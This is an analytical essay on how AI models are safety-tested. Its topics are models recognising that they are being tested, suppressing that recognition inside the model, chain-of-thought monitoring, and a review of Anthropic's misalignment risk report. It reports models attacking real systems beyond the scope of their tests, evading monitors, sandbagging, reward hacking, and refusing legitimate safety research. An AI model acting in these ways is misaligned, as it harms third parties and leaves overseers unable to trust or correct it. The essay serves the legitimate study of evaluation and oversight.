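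The table is optimistic because it treats recognition as a matter of chance in each session. Recognition probably depends mostly on the scenario, so a model that recognises a scenario once is likely to recognise it in the next thousand runs. Anthropic took this view of Claude Haiku 4.5 in the model's 2025 system card, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. It declined to report full results from a suite about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model had often mentioned that it was in a test. Since the suite consisted of "many similar variants of three core scenarios", Anthropic expected that the model had recognised the tests throughout, even when it didn't say so.

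Testers could discard the sessions in which a model mentions a test, but this would remove too few. By AISI's figures for Opus 4.6, it would remove at most 2.3% of sessions, while the model could recognise 45.5% as tests if asked. At least 44% of the remaining sessions would be recognisable. The share the model notices unprompted may be lower, because recognising a test is easier when asked, but mentions alone can't establish that share.

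### Suppressing internal signs of recognition

Recognition matters only if a and b differ. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

Anthropic tried to measure the effect by suppressing the model's recognition of a test. Its researchers first looked for patterns of internal activity that might represent this recognition. For example, they recorded the model's activity on a sentence saying that the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation, and on another saying that it was talking with a user. They subtracted the second recording from the first to get a pattern that should represent the difference. They found four patterns from such pairs and ten more with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activity into features people can label. They then pushed the model's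 activity away from each pattern in turn, at every token, and observed how the model behaved.

The main test had 100 invented scenarios in which the model could gain something by acting wrongly, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without suppression, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in more than 80% of the scenarios and acted wrongly in none. By the rule of three, finding no wrong actions in 100 scenarios would normally put the rate of wrong action below 3%. With suppression, the rate rose to 8% or 9% for the most effective patterns. For most patterns, it was between 1% and 5%, or still zero.

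A strong enough disturbance might make any model behave badly, whether or not it believes it is being tested. The researchers checked this by disturbing the model in the same way with ten randomly chosen features. It mentioned tests somewhat less often but never behaved badly.

The effect varied with the kind of test:

| Test | Mentions a test, no suppression | Acts wrongly, no suppression | Acts wrongly, most effective suppression |
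|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The research test had only 50 prompts, so "a few percent" means one or a few cases. Recognition seems to explain some of Sonnet 4.5's clean record, but probably not most of its improvement over the older Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 acted wrongly in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the research ones, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any suppression. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved partway through training, was more sensitive to suppression, and with some patterns suppressed it acted wrongly more often than Sonnet 4.

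The figure of 8% or 9% is not an estimate of b, because it is the highest of 14 results and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the suppression by hand to get the largest effect that didn't garble the model's answers. Both choices raise the figure, although incomplete suppression would lower it. A pattern could also mix recognition with something else, such as attention to ethics, although the sentences used to find the patterns don't mention right or wrong. In one case, the model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves on its own. Anthropic thought the suppression might have damaged its reasoning.

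### The same experiment on Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6 with four patterns. As a control, it used patterns from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. In simulated conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing one of the four patterns caused a moderate rise in misbehaviour, while suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. Most of the increase was in complying with harmful requests from users or harmful instructions from businesses. With that pattern suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than an unmodified Opus 4.5 but less often than Sonnet 4.5.

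Misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes. Suppression also had no significant effect on scores for two sets of biology questions, so the result gave no sign that the model was deliberately scoring low on them.

The blackmail result is weaker than it looks, because suppression did not remove all of the recognition. Anthropic checked this with an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words. It applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing recognition if any description mentioned a test. Suppression had nearly eliminated the model's own mentions of a test, but a fairly high share of responses still showed recognition by this measure. The measure could overstate recognition, because an oracle that wrongly mentioned a test in 2% of its descriptions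 would flag 64% of responses (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) even if the model never recognised a test.

Another, more reassuring explanation for the rise in misbehaviour is that suspicion may help the model notice harmful requests. If someone asks for help with a crime in an oddly convenient way, the model may suspect a trap and refuse, and it might do the same with a real criminal. Suppressing the suspicion would then remove a safeguard that works in real use, and the experiment would overstate how much worse the model behaves outside tests.

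Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse than its tests had indicated if it were far less aware of being evaluated. It reached a similar view of Claude Sonnet 5 later in 2026. That model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier ones, and its internal activity was largely enough to tell tests from real use, but Anthropic had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects". For blackmail and sabotage, the evidence for this view comes from experiments that reduced recognition of tests without eliminating it.

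### Mistaking real people for part of a test

Volkswagen's cars behaved better when they detected a test, but an AI model may behave worse, because it may not count harm to a simulated person as harm. It can also mistake a real situation for a test.

In July 2026 AISI was running hacking tests in which models had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical report as quoted by Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the company's Claude Mythos 5 model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts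 to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". The model still seems to have decided that the developers it was dealing with were part of the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI then studied the model's behaviour in simulated copies of the test. As in the real incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI found similar results in models from other companies.

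Testers can't predict what the model will do from what it says about the situation. It answered that an attack would harm real people. Either it believed this and attacked anyway, or it took its targets for simulated people and its answer did not reflect what it believed. In the second case it was right about its targets, however poor its reasons, because these copies were simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that everything is simulated.

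### Evidence that changed what the model said

In September 2026 Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a company's database.

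During the incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated and clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of that evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could recognise the real internet but mostly failed to do so during a long task. AISI's figures for Opus 4.6 come from direct questions about conversations, so they may also be a poor guide to what a model recognises while it works.

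Anthropic next replayed the transcript from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet worked better. This stopped it from uploading the package by its original route in every replay, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do it. A statement's position may matter as well as its wording. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

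Other models also failed to stop reliably when they recognised that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it. An unreleased research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but in replays from the same point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of these exercises, in which the only solution was off limits. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the correct belief that the situation was at least partly fake. The rates may therefore be higher than they would be if the models believed the people involved were real. The auditor that ran the simulation was also trying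 to provoke bad behaviour.

In the formula above, a could then be larger than b, whereas the suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 suggest that a was smaller than b in the invented scenarios. The rate from a recognisable test is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on the rate in use, unless testers know whether recognition raises or lowers the rate in that kind of situation.

### Spending the budget on realism

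Extra runs of a recognisable test add little, so testers have to spend more of their budget on the situation they put the model in. Some improvements are simple repairs. During Opus 4.6's training, one group of internal features linked to tests became active for good reason in about one transcript in 1,000. Some of these transcripts involved broken tasks, such as one that relied on an empty database and another that asked for a proof of a false theorem.

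Other improvements take more work. For its automated audits of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used about 750 scenarios, which took its researchers many person-days to devise. It added a filter for needlessly unrealistic moves by the auditor, and gave the auditor samples of real internal transcripts, code and documents to imitate. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 in these audits, but Anthropic did not take this as proof that the scenarios had become convincing, because other evidence indicated that the model often recognised tests without saying so.

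Models sometimes refuse to help with safety research. Opus 4.6 refused to write software that would make test prompts harder to recognise, on the grounds that the request was deceptive and would undermine safety testing. It refused 14% of a set of reasonable safety research requests, down from around 60% for the previous generation.

Realism also becomes harder to achieve as models improve. In its simulated hacking exercises, Anthropic suspected that some messages from supposed humans, which a language model had written, gave the simulation away because they read like a model's writing. Using real websites and real people would solve that problem, but AISI's tests included both, and the model attacked them. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its hacking tests. Testers looking for dangerous behaviour therefore have to build a convincing copy of the outside world or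 accept that the model may recognise the test.

### Records of real use

Testers can also get realistic prompts by reusing real ones. Anthropic took 9,000 random requests that its staff had made to Claude Code, its programming agent, and ran them again with Opus 4.6. It found no sabotage. By the rule of three, this puts the rate of sabotage below one in 3,000 for requests of that kind, if the check would have caught every case.

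The requests are realistic because staff made them for their own work, but perhaps few offered any reason or opportunity for sabotage. Testers can write a tempting scenario instead, but it may not be realistic. In one such scenario, Anthropic asked models to write a filter that would cost the company money with every alert. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the filter, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time. Anthropic called the scenario "somewhat leading and contrived".

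Old records also stop matching once a new model takes a different step from the old one, such as opening another file or running another command. The tester then has to supply a result that the record may not contain. Outside testers can use a company's internal records only if the company shares them or lets the testers work inside the company.

Searching records for harm that has already happened requires no simulation, but the search can be enormous. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Even at one cent per transcript, that review would cost $92,000, and some of the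 sessions in question had lasted more than a day. The search found no other case of similar severity, but it could not show what the models would do in situations they had never encountered.

### Measuring recognition inside the model

Once testers have the right patterns, suppression takes little work to run because they can reuse an existing test suite instead of writing a more realistic one. But they need access to the model's weights, and they test an altered model that customers will never use. Freedman had the same worry about programs that engineers rewrite to make them easier to test.

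Testers can also read a model's internal activity without altering it. Anthropic did this for the PyPI incident with a tool that turns activity into written explanations. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 steps, but in 44 of them (19%) the tool's explanation indicated that the environment was real. This may mean the model had doubts it did not state. But the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic considered the result inconclusive on its own.

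Testers also can't assume that a pattern that matters in one model will matter in the next. Anthropic suppressed patterns in Sonnet 4.5 during simulated audits, and suppressing two of them increased bad behaviour most clearly. One of the two came from a pair of sentences about a fictional and a real scenario. Suppressing a pattern from the same pair of sentences had little effect on Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the audits and the strength of the suppression also differed, but testers who had reused only that pair on Opus 4.6 would have missed most of the effect Anthropic found.

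## Readable reasoning as a way to make models easier to test

Patterns in a model's internal activity are hard to find and may not carry over to the next model, so it would help testers if a model wrote out its reasoning. Engineers often build products to be easy to test, a practice called design for testability. Chip designers add circuits that let testers set and read values inside a chip, and Voas and Miller advised programmers to make components return more of their internal state. The closest equivalent for AI models is the reasoning that many of them now write before they answer.

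### What a chain of thought is

Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. A model might work through a sum line by line, or compare three ways of fixing a bug before picking one. People used to get models to reason this way by asking them to think step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to do it by rewarding good final answers. They mostly don't grade the reasoning itself, so training puts little pressure on it to look harmless.

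A monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives two reasons why this might work. First, hard tasks require written reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token up through a fixed stack of layers. A transformer can carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom only by writing it down as a token and reading it again, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text. Second, models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to.

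Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. Much more training that rewards only the answer could make the reasoning drift away from normal English. If developers grade the reasoning, models may learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that models under strong supervision of this kind can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. New designs might also let models reason at length internally without writing any of it down. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how readable the reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

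### Thirteen evaluations and one score

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) announced a large study of this kind by Melody Guan and colleagues. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The study has 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- *Intervention.* Testers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor has to work out from the reasoning that the hint was responsible.
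- *Process.* The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that needs one of certain theorems. The monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- *Outcome property.* Testers can check something about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The score is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases that it clears. Suppose a model cheats in 100 sessions and behaves well in another 100. A monitor that catches 80 of the bad sessions and clears 90 of the good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25.

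Very different monitors can get the same score. One that catches 72% of cheating with no false alarms scores 0.72, and so does one that catches all of it but flags 28% of honest sessions. The score also doesn't account for how common cheating is. If one session in 1,000 involves cheating, a monitor that catches 80% of cheating and flags 10% of honest sessions will have only about one correct flag in 126.

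Another difficulty with intervention tests is that nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks option B 20% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. The hint must have caused at least 40 of those 60 percentage points, or two thirds of the B answers. If the monitor finds the hint's influence in 30% of B answers, it has caught at most 0.30 ÷ 0.67, or 45%, of the answers the hint caused.

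This calculation needs many samples. With 30 answers in each condition and a true rate of 50% in both, the two measured rates will differ by 13 points or more about a third of the time. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe how such noise misled them. In a test for sandbagging, monitorability seemed to fall late in a model's training because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, which left the monitor little to detect. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a hint has a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this change, the results from late in training have too few valid cases to report.

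### Longer reasoning, smaller models and stronger monitors

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and that in almost every test, monitoring a model's reasoning worked much better than monitoring only its actions and answers. One exception was Scruples, which tests whether the reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user. Monitorability there was very low.

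Monitorability rose as models reasoned for longer. In the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, it also rose during the early steps of reinforcement learning, but further training made little difference. To study the effect of size, the researchers trained a family of models, the largest of which used 100 times as much computing in its initial training as the smallest, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasons for a long time can roughly match a large one that reasons briefly in ability, and its reasoning is easier to monitor.

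Using a smaller model that reasons for longer takes more computing and often slightly reduces ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Suppose a large model needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning for a task and a small one needs 10,000. If the small model costs a fifth as much per token, it costs twice as much per task, and users wait longer for an answer. OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so it is uncertain how much monitorability a given amount of extra computing provides.

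Testers can also learn more from a model without changing it. Larger monitors and monitors that reasoned for longer did better, and the extra effort improved their results faster when they could read the model's reasoning. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning that the question prompted, since the model's direct answers revealed less. Testers can limit the extra work by asking follow-up questions only in suspicious cases.

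### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A program that returns its internal state returns the values it is using, but a chain of thought is text that the model generates, and it may leave out what produced the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Guan and colleagues reply that monitoring doesn't require complete faithfulness. A model that multiplies two long numbers may never write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can supply this step can still follow the calculation. This is a fair defence of leaving out such steps, but it doesn't help with an influence that the monitor has no reason to suspect.

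In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested such influences on seven reasoning models. They added an irrelevant detail to each task, such as a remark that one airline has been criticised over its labour practices. In one version, the user mentioned the detail in passing. In the other, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. The monitor knew which detail to look for. The last column applies Kaur's likelihood ratio to the passing remarks, assuming no false alarms. It gives the factor by which reasoning with no sign of the detail should raise the odds that the detail had no effect.

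| Task | Caught when told to hide it | Caught when mentioned in passing | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 1.2 |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates and patients | 68% | 57% | 2.3 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | about 19% | 1.2 |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 14 |

For the multiple-choice questions, the detail was a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to earlier examples. Models told to hide an influence often gave themselves away by mentioning the instruction in their reasoning. An influence was much easier to miss when the prompt didn't point it out. Testing a model by ordering it to misbehave secretly may therefore make monitoring look more effective than it is in ordinary use.

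Developers can make this worse with sensible instructions. When a system prompt told the models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing, they changed their choices almost as often as before, but the monitor caught only 5% of the changes.

Defenders of monitoring can answer that these influences are simple enough to act on without written reasoning, whereas serious sabotage would need planning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this by splitting the detail into a chain of facts, scattered through the prompt, that the models had to connect. On the everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51% for the details they could split this way. This partly supports the defence, but the monitor still missed about half. Most models needed written reasoning for chains of six links, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed it only for chains of 15. If the trend continues, stronger models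 will be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, studied cases where a model needed written reasoning to reach its answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. They used only cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning first. They then removed one detail at a time and sampled the reasoning again, up to 2,000 times per condition. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. These details almost never appeared as factors in the reasoning.

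A model might write out most of its reasoning and silently factor in the patient's sex at the end. To check this, the researchers took reasoning written without the detail and inserted the detail only when the model was ready to answer. This produced 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the written reasoning, perhaps by shifting many steps slightly, without being stated there as a reason.

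These were harmless influences in models of at most 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better for behaviour that a model must devote many consecutive steps to, but nobody has measured how many steps dangerous behaviours need. The experiments were also expensive, using about 5,000 hours on specialised processors. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost $15,000, about four times the cost of AISI's suite of 71 hacking tasks.

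### Whether monitorability belongs to the model

OpenAI calls monitorability a two-sided property because it depends on both the model and the monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, write that it refers to "the intrinsic properties of the evaluated model", independent of what the monitor can do. But they measure it using OpenAI's score and one monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and describe a higher score as better monitorability with respect to that monitor. They check their results with a second monitor, but it is of similar size and from the same developer, so agreement between the two would be little evidence of what a very different monitor would find.

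An intrinsic definition is possible in principle. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, imagine an ideal monitor that knows exactly how the model turns reasoning into answers and how to judge each answer. They compare its accuracy when it reads the prompt and the reasoning with its accuracy when it reads only the prompt. The gain, δ, satisfies

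0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2I),

where I is the information that the reasoning adds about the property in question (in natural units). If I is 0.02, for example, reading the reasoning can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. No monitor's skill enters into δ, although the property and the mix of prompts still do.

Anwar and colleagues describe two ways real monitors fall short of the ideal. A monitor may wrongly infer how the reasoning leads to the answer, or evaluate the answer incorrectly even if it could predict it perfectly. For example, if a model has learned to reason in a private code, its reasoning may be full of information that a copy of the model can use but an outside monitor can't. Testers who get a low score from one monitor therefore don't know whether the reasoning lacks the information or the monitor failed to extract it.

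The dispute would matter less if every monitor ranked models in the same order. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested a closely related question. It used three methods to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint in 10,276 cases where the hint had changed an open model's answer. A search for set phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases, the same search followed by a vote among three language models found it in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 69.7%.

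The models' rankings also changed with the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 models by the combined method and seventh by Claude's judgement, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Four models kept the same rank, including the one in last place, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.67. Some of the disagreement arose because the phrase search looked for a mention of the hint, whereas Claude judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. Monitors that all apply the same criterion might agree better. Checking this is cheap once the reasoning has been generated, since Claude's judgements cost $48.99 in total, or about half a cent per case.

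Other evidence suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the models. Duzan and Cooper Stickland rescored three of their four tasks with two other judge models and two other sets of instructions, and the misses persisted. But how the models ranked depended on the task. For the everyday choices with a simple remark, the monitor caught 6% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 31% for Grok 3 Mini. When the models had to connect a chain of facts, it caught 76% for Opus and 33% for Grok. A single monitorability score for each model would hide this reversal.

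### Training models to be readable

Developers could also try to raise monitorability through training, much as programmers rewrite code to make it easier to test. Sisodia (2026) suggests in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* that models be designed to be observable from the start. Xiong and colleagues provide some evidence that training can help. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers and the required format, and measured how monitorability changed.

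| Change in training | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Later stage of instruction-following tasks, 4-billion model | 0.542 | 0.639 |
| Later stage of instruction-following tasks, 1.5-billion model | 0.420 | 0.566 |
| Limit on response length raised from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, 1.5-billion model | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Hard mathematics problems instead of easy ones, 1.5-billion model | 0.39 | 0.21 |

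Instruction-following tasks require the model to satisfy stated constraints. Some of the benefit of these tasks may come from extra training, since the models with the later stage trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800. The result on length doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied the length limit during training. Gains in ability did not reliably predict gains in monitorability, and the two sometimes moved in opposite directions.

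A higher score may not mean more faithful reasoning. In these models, higher scores were associated with more attention to the prompt and often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Most of the tests place a hint in the prompt, so a model could score well by discussing the prompt carefully, even if its answer depended little on its reasoning. The researchers tested this dependence by changing the end of the reasoning to see whether the answer also changed. The results mostly agreed with the score for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

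Anwar and colleagues tried to strengthen that link directly, using a training method that doesn't require anyone to label good or bad behaviour. For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains of thought, each with an answer. It earns an extra reward when an answer is more likely after its own chain of thought than it is on average across all 16. If those two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the raw reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, before adjustments for length and scale.

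The researchers tested this on difficult mathematics problems with a planted loophole: any negative number counted as correct. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, rewarded for both its score and its monitor's approval, learned to write plausible reasoning and then give a cheating answer. With the extra reward, it cheated less and its reasoning was more open. In theory, a model could collect this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning, but the researchers didn't see this. The method isn't tailored to a particular monitor. A model rewarded for helping one fixed monitor might be harder for another monitor to read.

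### A less readable successor

Developers can also damage monitorability by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded the reasoning of some models during training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in monitorability, though OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research reviewed the post and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about releasing those models.

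A much larger change came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths", so shorter answers alone don't explain the fall.

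Astra can also control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast gives success rates of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. In March, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters, but that figure may not be comparable with the other two because long reasoning is harder to control.

Forkast attributes the lower readability to recurrent depth, a design that runs the same layers several times, so the model can take more steps before it has to write anything down. That would fit the warning from Korbak and colleagues about new designs. But the researcher Sebastian Raschka, quoted by Sify, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that this design caused the change. A new design also doesn't necessarily reduce monitorability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a model that generates text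 by diffusion was about as monitorable as its ordinary counterpart, even though it wrote less reasoning.

OpenAI's 2025 finding that further reinforcement learning did little harm was therefore a poor guide to a model released nine months later. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags relied partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

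## The cost of checking Anthropic's claim of low risk

Developers use tests of hacking ability, refusals, hidden behaviour and written reasoning to support much broader safety claims. In August 2026 Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for the models it had on 15 July 2026. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR published a review of the claim in October.

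### Eight claims behind one rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the report is 186 pages long and that Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "very low" in February, then raised it to "low" after its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises, though it thought the evidence could still support the older rating.

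The two most capable models covered were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use of the models than from its own. Staff use the models to write software and generate training data, so a misaligned model inside the company might be able to tamper with its successors.

The argument has eight parts, paraphrased here.

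| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed | Abilities |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Tendencies |
| 3. Severe misalignment that appears everywhere and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Tendencies |
| 4. Expected harm from unnoticed severe misalignment in particular situations is low | Tendencies |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind in claim 4 | Anthropic's safeguards |
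| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | Anthropic's safeguards |
| 7. Anthropic has considered enough ways in which things could go wrong | Anthropic's analysis |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | People with access |

Half of these claims are about something other than the model. A tester with a perfect copy of Mythos 5 and an unlimited budget could not settle claims 5 to 8 without also examining the company.

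Claim 3 rests on four pieces of evidence. Anthropic argues that its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment assessment each make such misalignment unlikely. It argues that its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and the particular training these models received each make it somewhat unlikely. It then combines these four judgements into an overall verdict of "very unlikely".

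This is reasonable if the pieces of evidence are fairly independent. Suppose earlier models suggest a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of one to four. If each of the two arguments about training halves the odds and the alignment assessment divides them by five, the chance falls to about 1.2%. This example uses invented numbers but follows the structure of Anthropic's argument.

However, Anthropic's evidence that its earlier models behaved well comes largely from similar tests. If those tests cannot detect this kind of misalignment, the assessment of the new model is worthless, as is most of the experience with the old ones. An observer who then starts from even odds and keeps only the two arguments about training arrives at 20%. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same problem with a company's track record in flight software.

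Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. Two of the four limitations it states are that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment that appears only in particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A misaligned Claude would have a reason to approve the assessment, so Claude's approval is weak evidence, but people can check any specific mistake it points out.

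### METR's verdict

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

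METR and Anthropic therefore agree on the rating and disagree about most of the reasons for it. The disagreement matters because the reasons determine how long the rating will stay true. Roughly, the risk is

m × c × u,

where m is the chance that a model is severely misaligned, c is the chance that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and u is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. Take m as 10%, c as one in 1,000 and u as 50%. The risk is then one in 20,000, and nearly all of the comfort comes from c.

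If a later model raises c to 10% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes one in 200. To bring it back to one in 20,000 through safeguards alone, Anthropic would need u to be one in 200. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 600 realistic attempts to get past the safeguards, with no successes. The model making the attempts would also have to be as good at evasion as the one Anthropic is worried about.

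The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because c and u are likely to rise together. A misaligned model capable enough to cause a catastrophe is probably also better at finding gaps in the safeguards. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs for a similar reason.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for the review. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without those examples, even a careful reader of the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the safeguards.

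Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change any conclusion during Anthropic's check of the text. This is good evidence about this one review. But if a company holds a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed, and they can't tell from those whether it vetoed others.

Testing also takes calendar time. The review appeared 67 days after the report and 97 days after the date the claim refers to. By then METR had published a summary of its tests of a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. The verdict was still useful as a judgement on Anthropic's methods, which change more slowly than its models, but it came too late to help anyone deciding in July whether to keep using Model 2.

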